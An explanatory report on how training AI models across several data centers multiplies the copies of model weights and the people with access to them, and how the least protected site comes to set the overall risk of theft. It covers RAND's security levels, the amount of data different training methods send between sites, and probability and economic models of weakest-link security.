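# How Training AI Models Across Several Sites Exposes Their Weights to Theft

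## Model weights, and why their training is spread over several sites

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of mathematical operations, and weights, which determine what those operations produce. Such a model often has hundreds of billions of weights or more. At the start of training, the weights are close to random and the output is gibberish. Over weeks or months, many thousands of specialized chips repeatedly run text through the model, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly. The trained model's abilities, such as writing software or translating Finnish, depend on the final values of the weights.

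For years developers usually trained a model inside a single data center. The largest AI companies have begun to split the training of one model across several data centers connected by fast optical fiber. Their main reason is electricity. In multi-site training, a site is one data center campus with its own physical perimeter, staff and network boundary. The sites need the weights to do their share of the training, and someone might steal weights from any place that holds them.

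### What a thief gets

The research organization RAND (2024) focused its report on securing model weights, rather than training data or source code, because weights are the end product of all the expensive parts of AI development. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a company also needs data and know-how to put that money to use. Someone who copies the finished weights gets the model without needing any of these.

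The thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief may also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Running a very large model still takes servers full of AI chips, so a lone hacker would gain less from a theft than a government would.

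The weights are large by comparison, but they can still fit on a single portable drive. A model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. RAND nevertheless counted size as a help to the defender, because transferring terabytes is easier to notice than transferring a page of code.

The developer also permanently loses control of a stolen copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) ranked the loss of expensive intellectual property below two other harms: the thief can remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. RAND counted one certain, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

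The people most likely to want the weights of a current model are probably those who would use it quietly, above all governments and companies trying to catch up. Banerjee argues in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a quick list of motives for theft, that attackers would not profit from serving a stolen model to the public. He also regards states as a worse threat than less capable attackers.

There is good evidence that such companies want the models' capabilities. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models, likely with their government's awareness. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which doesn't require stealing weights. The campaigns could even suggest that rivals have an easier option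 than theft, but rivals can't distill a model that is still in training and answers no outside customers, so the weights are the obvious target for a rival that wants such a model early.

Curiosity is a motive too. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described how a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back as too dangerous to release. They reportedly got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, which no developer can do to someone who has a copy of the weights.

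### RAND's security levels

To compare defenses, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random. SL2 covers most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

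RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts agreed closely on what the lower levels require but hardly agreed on the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. If that estimate, now well over a year old, was roughly right, the industry began spreading its training runs across sites while its defenses were still too weak to stop the attackers who could best use the weights.

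### Why one place is not enough

Training works best when all the chips are close together, because they must constantly combine their results, and a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists further drawbacks of using several sites: more points of failure, more complicated software, and permits from several states instead of one. Developers accept these drawbacks to get enough electricity for training.

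The largest planned campuses would draw a gigawatt or more, about as much as the world's biggest aluminium smelters. Epoch AI reports that in the United States, a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Construction can be faster. The dates in *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centers, suggest that Microsoft took about 33 months to get from the first land clearing to a working building. A company waiting for a grid connection could therefore finish a building long before it has the power to run it. Some companies generate their own electricity on site while they wait, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid supply.

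Utilities have their own reasons to prefer smaller customers. If demand for AI drops or an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility that built transmission lines for one enormous campus is left with unused lines, whereas it could find new buyers for a few hundred megawatts at each of several sites. The grid also has more spare capacity than its peak loads suggest. Epoch AI outlined a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run that would draw on 23 existing gas plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare.

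Developers themselves give the same explanation. Microsoft wrote in *Infinite scale* (November 2025) that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, attributes the spread of Meta's training across several regions to energy demand and grid constraints.

### Who trains across sites

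Google was an early adopter of multi-site training. Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, a page of notes on the practice, quotes Thomas Kurian of Google saying that the company trained the first Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Each group of 4,096 chips held its own complete copy of the model. *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an industry analysis by Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), also reported that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centers. It mapped the campuses that Google was then linking: three around Council Bluffs and Omaha, some 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Epoch AI describes the training of the later Gemini 2.5 as split among nearby buildings.

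Two other developers have confirmed something similar, though it is less clear that their training spanned sites that are separate for security purposes. Meta has run training jobs across buildings, on more than 100,000 chips, since it began training Llama 4. Li and colleagues give distances that put those buildings on the order of ten kilometers apart, so they could be on neighboring campuses or on one very large campus. According to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough computing power for GPT-4.5, so the company turned to "multicluster training". A cluster is a group of networked machines, and two clusters can be at the same site.

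In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected a new data center in Atlanta, in operation since October, to its sister site in Wisconsin. The two belong to a family called Fairwater and are roughly 700 miles and five states apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World's First AI Superfactory'*. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, company executives describe a network of sites that works on one training job at a time, with OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI teams among the users. Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber to build the network. When asked, in effect, why the sites are so far apart, the company cited land and power.

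This announcement described a capability and did not name any model that the two sites had trained together. They could hardly have trained one at full capacity by then, because Epoch AI dates the start of operations at the first Wisconsin building to April 2026, five months after the announcement. Microsoft trained its MAI-Base-1 model on a single cluster "at one site", according to a technical report that Lockwood quotes. OpenAI trains its leading models both at Fairwater and in Abilene, Texas, but its account of the networking there does not mention a training run across both sites.

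By late 2026, the public record confirms joint training over short distances, certainly by Google and in some form by Meta and OpenAI. Companies have built for joint training over hundreds of miles, but none has publicly confirmed training a named commercial model that way. Epoch AI mentions a test in which Nvidia tried it with a model of 340 billion weights and two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Meta presents joint training across distant regions as its next step, and Li and colleagues have been experimenting with spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long to prepare for it. Companies may not confirm such training even if they do it, since a developer has little reason to advertise where its most valuable weights are.

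### How far the spreading will go

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one big campus whenever they can get it. It forecasts that developers will first build single sites of up to one or several gigawatts, and will favor a network of sites only for training runs above about 10 gigawatts. Each site in the network would supply between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts.

Building plans in 2026 confirm the preference for large sites. The Wisconsin site had 369 megawatts of power for computing in July, and Epoch AI projects 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028, after Microsoft redrew part of the site to fit nine more buildings. However, events seem to be happening in a different order from the forecast. Microsoft laid its long-distance network before the first of those buildings was running, and Google and Meta divided their training when their campuses were far below 10 gigawatts.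 Li and colleagues go further, writing that single locations cannot support hundreds of thousands of chips working in step. That seems too strong as a general rule, given Microsoft's plans for Wisconsin alone, but it does suggest that Meta has reached the limit of a single site sooner than Epoch AI expected.

Developers seem to be both enlarging their campuses and linking them. For the security of the weights, the realistic comparison over the next few years is therefore between one huge site and perhaps two to five huge sites. The 23 modest sites in Epoch AI's thought experiment would be much harder to guard.

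### The argument in four claims

RAND advises developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and, at the higher security levels, use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The argument against multi-site training is that it puts copies on more systems, gives more people access, and requires data to leave each site faster.

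The argument that training at several sites exposes a model's weights to theft rests on four claims. First, such training creates more copies of the weights, in the chips' working memory and in the saved versions from which a run can restart. Second, more people can reach those copies, because each site has its own guards, technicians and suppliers. Third, a copy from a badly protected site is as useful to a thief as one from the best-protected site, so the weakest site may decide whether the weights are safe. Fourth, a limit on outgoing traffic (a bandwidth cap) low enough to make copying a model impractically slow would also halt training, because the links between sites have to carry so much data.

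## What each site holds and what passes between sites

The way a developer divides the work of training determines how many copies of the weights are created and how much data the links between sites have to carry. The developer can give every site the whole model and a share of the training data. It can do the same but let the sites work alone for long stretches. It can also split the model and give each site a piece, or train at one site while the others run the model on practice tasks. Only splitting the model avoids putting a complete copy at every site.

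### Synchronous data parallelism

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and compute a gradient, which contains one small correction for every weight. Under data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then add their gradients, and each applies the same total to its copy, so the copies stay identical. In the synchronous version, the sites do this after every batch, and none can start the next batch until the sum is complete.

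A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so each exchange is about as large as the model. Someone who recorded one gradient could not run the model with it. But a link that can carry a gradient every few seconds could carry the weights just as quickly.

Epoch AI worked out an extreme case for its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites. It assumed a model of 72 trillion weights, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but Epoch AI estimated that beyond about 1.1 billion tokens they hardly improve the gradient. At that batch size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps, or one about every five seconds. Each exchange between sites would have to finish within a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent.

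The sites would form a ring and split the gradient into 23 pieces. Each piece passes from neighbor to neighbor, with every site adding its own numbers, and the total then continues around the ring until every site has it. With all the pieces moving at once in both directions, each link carries about one model's worth of data each way, and adding more sites barely changes that amount. At two bytes per number, this is about 1.1 petabits, or 140 terabytes. A link of 6 petabits per second would carry it in roughly 190 milliseconds, and the trip through 4,800 kilometers of fiber would add another 24 milliseconds.

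Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost only $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. A developer that can afford the sites therefore has little financial reason to save on bandwidth.

Present-day models need much less. In its test over 1,000 kilometers, Nvidia first trained its Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 chips in one Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number of chips split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The split run kept over 96 percent of the original speed, even though a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The chips in each data center combined their gradients before sending them to the other site, which minimized traffic on the long link. At two bytes per number, one combined gradient for the model's 340 billion weights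 is 680 gigabytes.

Microsoft's long-distance AI network has far more capacity than that. Lockwood quotes the company's Scott Guthrie as saying that it supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth. A single link with all of that capacity could carry the four-terabyte gradient of a two-trillion-weight model in under a tenth of a second.

Some forms of data parallelism don't store a full copy of the weights in each place. Meta's training across buildings uses fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a slice of the weights. Before the chips compute a layer of the model, they gather its slices from one another. One building might therefore store half of the model and another building the rest, but both still assemble every layer during each training step. The link between the buildings therefore carries weights as well as gradients.

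Meta could instead keep a full copy of the model in each building and send only gradients between them. Li and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, which combines gradients within each group of chips before sending any across the link. It used more memory but trained a small model about 7 percent faster when the link had very low bandwidth. Longer links tend to have less bandwidth, so keeping a full copy at each site is probably the better choice when sites are far apart.

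Meta trained its most recent models on a single campus, where the weights can move between buildings without leaving the perimeter. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips working as one machine across several buildings in New Albany, Ohio. Meta plans to expand this to about a million chips.

### Low-communication training

Without dedicated fiber, synchronous training quickly becomes impractical. Epoch AI calculated that in one second, a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry the gradient of a model with only about 560 million weights. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") avoids this problem by having sites exchange data less often.

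Each site again holds a full copy. From a common starting point, it takes a number of ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own data and without consulting the other sites. The copies drift apart, and an outer step then brings them back together. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the sites average these differences. A second optimization rule applies the average to the old weights as if it were a gradient. If θ stands for the shared starting weights, M for the number of sites, and θ₁ to θ_M for the weights that the sites have reached after H inner steps, the average difference is

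Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

Suppose a weight starts at 0.500, one site moves it to 0.510, and another moves it to 0.504. Plain averaging would set it to 0.507. DiLoCo's outer rule also uses the direction of earlier outer steps, which produces a better model.

The differences still contain one number for every weight, so each exchange is no smaller than before, but it happens only once every H steps. This divides the average traffic by H, though the traffic arrives in bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, smooths out the bursts by splitting the weights into fragments and exchanging them at different times.

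In April 2026, Google DeepMind published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method in which no site has to wait for all the others. Each group of chips that trains on its own is called a learner. A learner sends a fragment of its current weights to a program called the syncer, which merges it with fragments from whichever other learners are ready and sends back the result. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and keeps its own set of the weights. It has one part for each learner, and these parts exchange weight differences. If each part is at the same site as its learner, only the differences travel between sites, but otherwise the weights themselves do.

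The team used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment moved at every step and the equivalent of the whole model moved every 24 steps.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that its method needs 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional data parallelism. Those figures come from a simulation of a small model (5 billion weights) at eight data centers. Each step took one second, and the target was for the chips to spend 95 percent of their time computing. Part of the saving comes from rounding each number from 16 bits to 4, without which the method needs 3.3 gigabits per second. Synchronizing less often accounts for a further factor of 24. The remaining factor of about 2.5 presumably comes from sending data in the background while the chips keep computing.

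These requirements should grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A model with two trillion weights is 400 times as large as one with five billion, so Decoupled DiLoCo would need about 340 gigabits per second with one-second steps, or about 70 with five-second steps. Conventional data parallelism would need about 80 terabits per second with one-second steps, or about 16 with five-second steps. At that size, even Decoupled DiLoCo would need a much faster link than an ordinary business connection.

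The team also did a real run, training a model of 12 billion weights with eight learners in four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. According to the announcement, this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team had not given the conventional method the extra bandwidth that a developer would set aside for it in a large run. The team compared model quality only up to 9 billion weights, and at each size tested the results were close to those of conventional training.

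In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported a larger run, which trained a model of about 32 billion weights across a distance of 9,000 miles with 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth. At two bytes per weight, a copy of that model takes up 64 gigabytes, which a link with that bandwidth could carry in about 20 seconds. Both runs were small by commercial standards. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights.

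Decoupled DiLoCo sometimes sends complete copies of the weights between sites. When a learner returns after a long failure, it copies the weights and the optimizer's records from a working learner, and together these are three times the size of the weights alone. New learners start the same way. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues began with four learners and repeatedly raised the number for part of the run, to as many as 16, to imitate chips that are free only at certain times of day. With 16 learners, training took 62 percent as long as it did with four. The announcement presents this as a way to use spare chips wherever they are, including older ones. A developer that did so would be sending full copies of its weights to places it might not have chosen or secured for the training run.

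### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data. A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. With two sites, the developer could put the lower half of the stack at one and the upper half at the other. Someone who broke into either site would find only half the model, which makes the arrangement worth considering as a defense. A developer with four sites could run two such pairs side by side, each holding a full copy of the model.

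The first site runs a small part of the batch, called a microbatch, through its layers and sends the intermediate results, or activations, to the second. The second site finishes the calculation, measures the error, and sends back what the first site needs to correct its own weights. With only two sites, neither the weights nor their gradients have to cross the link.

Traffic depends on the amount of text and on the model's width, which is how many numbers a layer uses to represent each token. With a width of 16,384, a batch of 63 million tokens and two bytes per number, about two terabytes would cross the link in each direction at every step. Epoch AI gives that batch size as the largest in the training of DeepSeek's V3 model. Two terabytes is half the size of the gradient of a two-trillion-weight model, so a developer who divides the model between sites still needs a fast link.

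A pipeline between buildings would also be more sensitive to delays. Meta's buildings use data parallelism, so they exchange data twice per step, and most of the transfers can happen while the chips are computing. In a pipeline, they would have to exchange data twice for every microbatch and every group of layers that crosses the boundary, and chips would sit idle whenever a transfer arrived late.

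Which method is faster depends on the kind of model. Li and colleagues trained small models over links of various capacities, the lowest being a sixteenth of what the chips could send. For a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, they recommend data parallelism between buildings unless the batches are small. With a 17-billion-weight model on the lowest-capacity link, data parallelism was about 28 percent faster than pipeline parallelism.

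The result was the opposite for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks (experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. Adding experts adds weights and so makes the gradient larger, but the activations stay the same size. With 128 experts and the lowest-bandwidth link, pipeline parallelism was about 49 percent faster.

Several large models, including DeepSeek V3, are mixtures of experts, and Epoch AI's hypothetical model would use 4 trillion of its 72 trillion weights at a time. A developer with a low-bandwidth link between distant sites might therefore choose a pipeline for speed alone. However, the evidence is still limited. Li and colleagues ran the mixture-of-experts experiments on 128 chips and simulated 8,000. Meta's actual runs are far larger, and they use data parallelism between buildings and pipelines between groups of chips inside each building.

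### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, which developers often use after a model has learned from text, the model attempts tasks such as answering a question by searching research papers. A scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, generating the attempts often takes more than 90 percent of the training time.

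Generating attempts is easy to spread across sites because the machines doing it don't need anything from one another. But each group of machines needs a complete copy of the model and has to keep receiving fresh weights from the site that does the training, because attempts by an outdated version can make training unstable.

Miahi tried this with a model of 8.3 billion weights. One Nvidia chip did the training, while 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated attempts over ordinary internet connections. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, which he kept using during the run. The Macs stored each weight in about one byte instead of two, so a full copy took up 9 gigabytes. A typical home connection would take about ten minutes to download that, and the trainer published a new version about every ten minutes. The trainer therefore sent only the weights that had changed, about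 90 megabytes, which would take seven seconds to download.

The update can be so small because of rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of the changes in a single step disappear when the weights are rounded to the usual 16-bit format. Near 0.01, for example, neighboring values in that format are about 0.00006 apart. Reinforcement learning might move a weight by only 0.000001 at a time, so it can take dozens of steps in the same direction before the rounded value changes. The trainer keeps the precise values and sends a list of the rounded values that changed, which lets the receiving machine reconstruct the rounded weights exactly.

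Miahi and Belilovsky applied a related method to sites that all do training. In their largest test, it cut DiLoCo's traffic by a further factor of more than 17, and the results matched DiLoCo's on four models. These tests also used reinforcement learning. The first stage of training usually changes the weights by larger amounts, so the saving there would probably be smaller.

A thief needs a full copy of the weights to make use of a list of changes, and every machine that generates attempts has to start with a full copy. In Miahi's run, the trainer uploaded a complete set of weights to a commercial cloud storage service at every twentieth version. A Mac that joined late downloaded the latest full set and then applied the changes made since. One new machine was working with current weights after 124 seconds. Machines sent their attempts back to the trainer through the same service.

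At least one company uses a similar design commercially. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a paper on reducing this kind of traffic, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, generates attempts for its Composer 2 model on clusters in different places. Those clusters rebuild the current weights from a chain of changes kept in cloud storage.

The saving matters more for larger models. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model is two terabytes and would take almost 11 minutes to send over a link of 25 gigabits per second. An update a hundredth of that size would take about six seconds. Of the four ways to divide the work, reinforcement learning probably needs the least bandwidth between sites, but each site that generates attempts still holds the entire model.

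The table gives rough figures for a model with two trillion weights at two bytes each, or four terabytes in all. The figures follow from the ratios and examples above.

| Method | Share of the weights held per site | Data per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous data parallelism | All (in Meta's sharded version, a stored slice, plus every layer in turn during each step) | About 4 terabytes of gradients at every step |
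| Low-communication training | All | About 170 gigabytes at every step, or 40 with 4-bit rounding; each weight takes part once every 24 steps |
| Pipeline parallelism | Only the site's own layers, or about half with two sites | About 2 terabytes of intermediate results in each direction per step, in many small transfers |
| Reinforcement learning | All, both where the model trains and where it generates attempts | About 40 gigabytes of changed weights per update, plus a full copy for each new site |

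## Why the least protected site sets the risk

Unless a developer splits the model into pieces, every site that works on it needs access to all the weights. A thief therefore has to succeed at only one site, however well the others are protected.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose a developer has n sites, each with a full copy of the weights. In any given year, thieves have a probability p₁ of stealing the copy at the first site, p₂ at the second, and so on. If the outcome at one site has no bearing on the others, the probability that every copy stays safe is the product of the separate probabilities of safety. The probability of a theft is what remains:

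P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Nobody knows the real values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no track record to estimate them from. Any figures are assumptions, but they are still useful for comparing arrangements.

If four sites each have a 1 percent risk of theft and a fifth has a 10 percent risk, the chance that all five copies stay safe is 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or about 86.5 percent, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of theft. Raising the weak site to the standard of the others would cut this to 4.9 percent. Halving the risk at all four strong sites instead would cut it only to 11.8 percent. Even perfect security at those four would leave a 10 percent chance, because the total can never be lower than the risk at the worst site.

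When the risks are small, P is close to their sum, which here is 14 percent, so removing one percentage point of risk lowers P by nearly the same amount at any site (about 0.96 points at the weak site and 0.87 at a strong one). The weak site matters most because it accounts for 10 of the 14 points, and because those points are probably the easiest to remove. Reducing its risk from 10 percent to 1 percent may only take measures that the other sites already have, while reducing a strong site's risk from 1 percent to half a percent may take something that nobody has worked out how to do.

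Adding sites raises the total risk even when every site is equally well protected. Five sites that each have a 1 percent risk of theft carry nearly five times the risk of one such site. To bring the total back to 1 percent, the developer would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.2 percent.

### When attackers can choose

Attackers choose their targets, but the calculation so far assumes that each site has some probability of being attacked regardless of what the others are like. If it would cost $50 million to break into any of the strong sites and $5 million to break into the weak one, a thief who knows this will spend $5 million. Doubling the cost of attacking the strong sites doesn't change that. To make theft more expensive, the developer has to improve the weak site until it is as hard to break into as the others, and then improve all five together.

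An attacker may not know which site is weakest. The table compares attackers who try every site, one attacker who tries only the weakest, and one who picks a site at random.

| Risk at each site | Attackers try every site | One attacker tries the weakest site | One attacker picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site at 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Five sites at 1% | 4.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Four sites at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% | 10% | 2.8% |
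| Four sites at 0.5%, one at 10% | 11.8% | 10% | 2.4% |

An attacker who can make only one attempt gains nothing from having five equally protected sites to choose from. So if attackers are few and selective, the number of sites matters less than the formula suggests, and the security of the weakest one matters more. A major government presumably has the resources to try several sites, so the first column is more realistic for the attackers that developers have most reason to fear.

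The last column suggests that a developer could gain a lot by hiding which site is weak. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, describe a similar effect with burglars. An alarm sign on one house sends burglars to a neighbor. But thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, a hidden tracking device, so it deters them from stealing any car. A developer whose sites all hold the same weights gains little from visible defenses at one site, since a thief can steal the same weights from another.

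Secrecy probably doesn't last long against a patient attacker, because looking around takes little effort. Nextgov's *Sands Casino Corporate Systems Eviscerated by Iranians* (2014) relays a Bloomberg account of an attack on Las Vegas Sands, a casino company whose chief executive had publicly endorsed a nuclear strike on Iran. The hackers first probed the edges of the company's networks and settled on a smaller casino in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. When they tried to guess passwords there, the staff added another layer of security to the accounts under attack. The hackers then got in through a server the casino used for testing web pages.

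RAND includes less secure copies of sensitive data in its list of 38 ways to steal weights. One of its examples is Uber, which lost user data to attackers who found backups kept outside its main systems with weaker protection. The case did not involve AI weights, but it suggests that attackers look for the easiest way in.

### Who pays for the weak site

A company that owned all its training sites would both pay to protect them and bear the loss from a theft. It might still misjudge the risk, but it would have a strong incentive to fix the weakest site. However, developers often train models at sites owned by other companies, as OpenAI does at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and the site's owner may lose much less from a theft than the model's owner.

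Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and the weak site's landlord $200 million in lost business. For $50 million a year, the landlord could reduce the risk at its site from 10 percent to 1 percent. In the five-site example, this would lower the overall chance of theft by 8.6 percentage points. That reduction would be worth about $860 million a year to the developer but only about $17 million to the landlord, so the landlord would not pay for it unless the developer insisted or shared the cost.

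In economics, Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied goods for which a community gets only the smallest amount that any member provides. Varian applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, comparing them to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. In Varian's model, each party weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its own effort. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbor, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the height of the whole wall. In multi-site training, that party is probably a landlord or supplier with no stake in the model beyond its contract.

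Even parties with equal stakes can end up with poor security. Kunreuther and Heal's main example is two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 percent chance of accepting a bomb that causes a loss of 1,000. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 20 percent chance that a bag transferred from it will bring a bomb onto the first airline's plane. Screening costs 95. If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 100 and is worth the money. If the other airline doesn't, screening prevents an expected loss of only 80, because a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 95 each, or neither does, and each expects to lose 280.

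In a computer network, one badly protected machine can endanger all the others, which further weakens the incentive to protect one's own. With the same figures and four unprotected neighbors, Kunreuther and Heal's formula puts the benefit of protecting one's own machine at about 41. The benefit approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbors grows. The owner of a training site could likewise see little point in paying to stop thieves who will probably get the weights from another site. An owner that expected to be blamed for a theft at its own site would have a stronger incentive than this suggests.

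Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because they can't rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in experiments. In Varian's model, adding identical parties doesn't affect security, but adding parties with different costs makes it worse, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is expensive. Multi-site training is therefore more worrying when the sites have different owners than when one company builds and runs them all.

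Varian also describes a contest between a defender and an attacker. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. Adding sites favors the attacker, because a developer with five sites may need five times as many fences and guards, while a thief still has to get past only one set. The disadvantage is smaller for software, since the developer can write a secure system once and install it everywhere.

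### From one site to the next

The hackers at the Bethlehem casino soon had access to almost every file there, but they wanted the company's main systems in Las Vegas. They ran a tool called Mimikatz to recover passwords used on the Bethlehem network. One belonged to a computer engineer who normally worked at headquarters and had logged in during a recent visit. They used that login to enter the Las Vegas servers, then wiped about three-quarters of them. RAND notes that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world, used Mimikatz in much the same way to move between machines.

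If the weak site has the weights, a thief doesn't need to go any further. But because of this second route, a site can be dangerous even if it holds no weights. Suppose the fifth site in the example has no copy and intruders still have a 10 percent chance of getting in. If they then have a 20 percent chance of reaching one of the other sites, the fifth site adds about 2 percentage points of risk, twice as much as a strong site with a full copy. The total risk is 5.9 percent, compared with 3.9 percent if the fifth site had no connection to the rest.

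Multi-site training tends to create such connections because one central organization coordinates all the sites, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Some system has to start jobs at every site and choose replacements for machines that fail. An intruder who took control of that system could run their own program wherever it has authority, including one that reads the weights.

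*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a "management zone" in each data center, which contains the job schedulers and the systems that keep track of users' identities. Administrators use it to configure all the other machines. It also connects to a small controller on each server that runs independently of the operating system and can replace the software that starts the machine. If several sites share one management zone, an administrator's password stolen at the least protected site could work at all of them.

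Guo and Tomlinson list multi-site training as a separate security threat, but their concern is that the long links between sites expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept traffic. Their general advice to adopt "zero trust" is still relevant to movement between sites, because it requires every user, device and program to keep proving its identity, even inside the network.

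Good internal barriers can stop an intruder partway. In Las Vegas, the hackers never got into a key IBM mainframe, so guests could still open their doors and the slot machines kept running. The 20 percent in the example above could be close to zero at a well-designed site, or close to 100 percent if every site accepts the same administrator passwords.

### Flaws that sites have in common

The formula assumes that a break-in at one site doesn't make a break-in at another more likely. This is unrealistic even if the sites aren't connected. A developer will probably use the same chips, software and procedures everywhere, so a flaw that an attacker finds at one site would exist at all of them.

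For a given level of risk at each site, shared flaws reduce the overall probability of theft. Suppose that each of five sites has a 1 percent risk, and half of that risk comes from a flaw that all five share. The chance of theft is then about 3 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if the sites' risks were independent. If all of the risk came from shared flaws, the chance would be 1 percent, the same as for a single site, because extra sites would not help an attacker who couldn't exploit those flaws.

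Such flaws do make an attack harder to contain. Someone who can enter all five sites can choose the one where copying the weights out is least likely to set off an alarm. If the developer catches an intruder at one site, it has to assume the others have intruders too. RAND points out that states keep and reuse their methods of attack, so each further use takes few extra resources. It cites an earlier finding that after someone develops an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, outsiders take a median of five years to detect the flaw.

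Using different systems at different sites probably does more harm than good when the aim is to protect weights, since different systems have different flaws and a thief needs only one. Security engineers often recommend variety so that a single flaw can't bring down everything, which makes sense for a power grid or a set of backups, where the aim is to keep at least something working. Variety is also hard to achieve. RAND describes PixieFail, a set of flaws in open-source software that starts up computers, which became public in January 2024. Many manufacturers had built the same code into their machines, and each had to issue its own fix. A developer that bought servers for two sites from two of these manufacturers might have had the same flaws at both.

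### Layers and pieces

*The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay on computer security, rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. It argues that engineers build spare capacity into secure systems rather than building them as chains. An airplane, for example, can keep flying after an engine fails.

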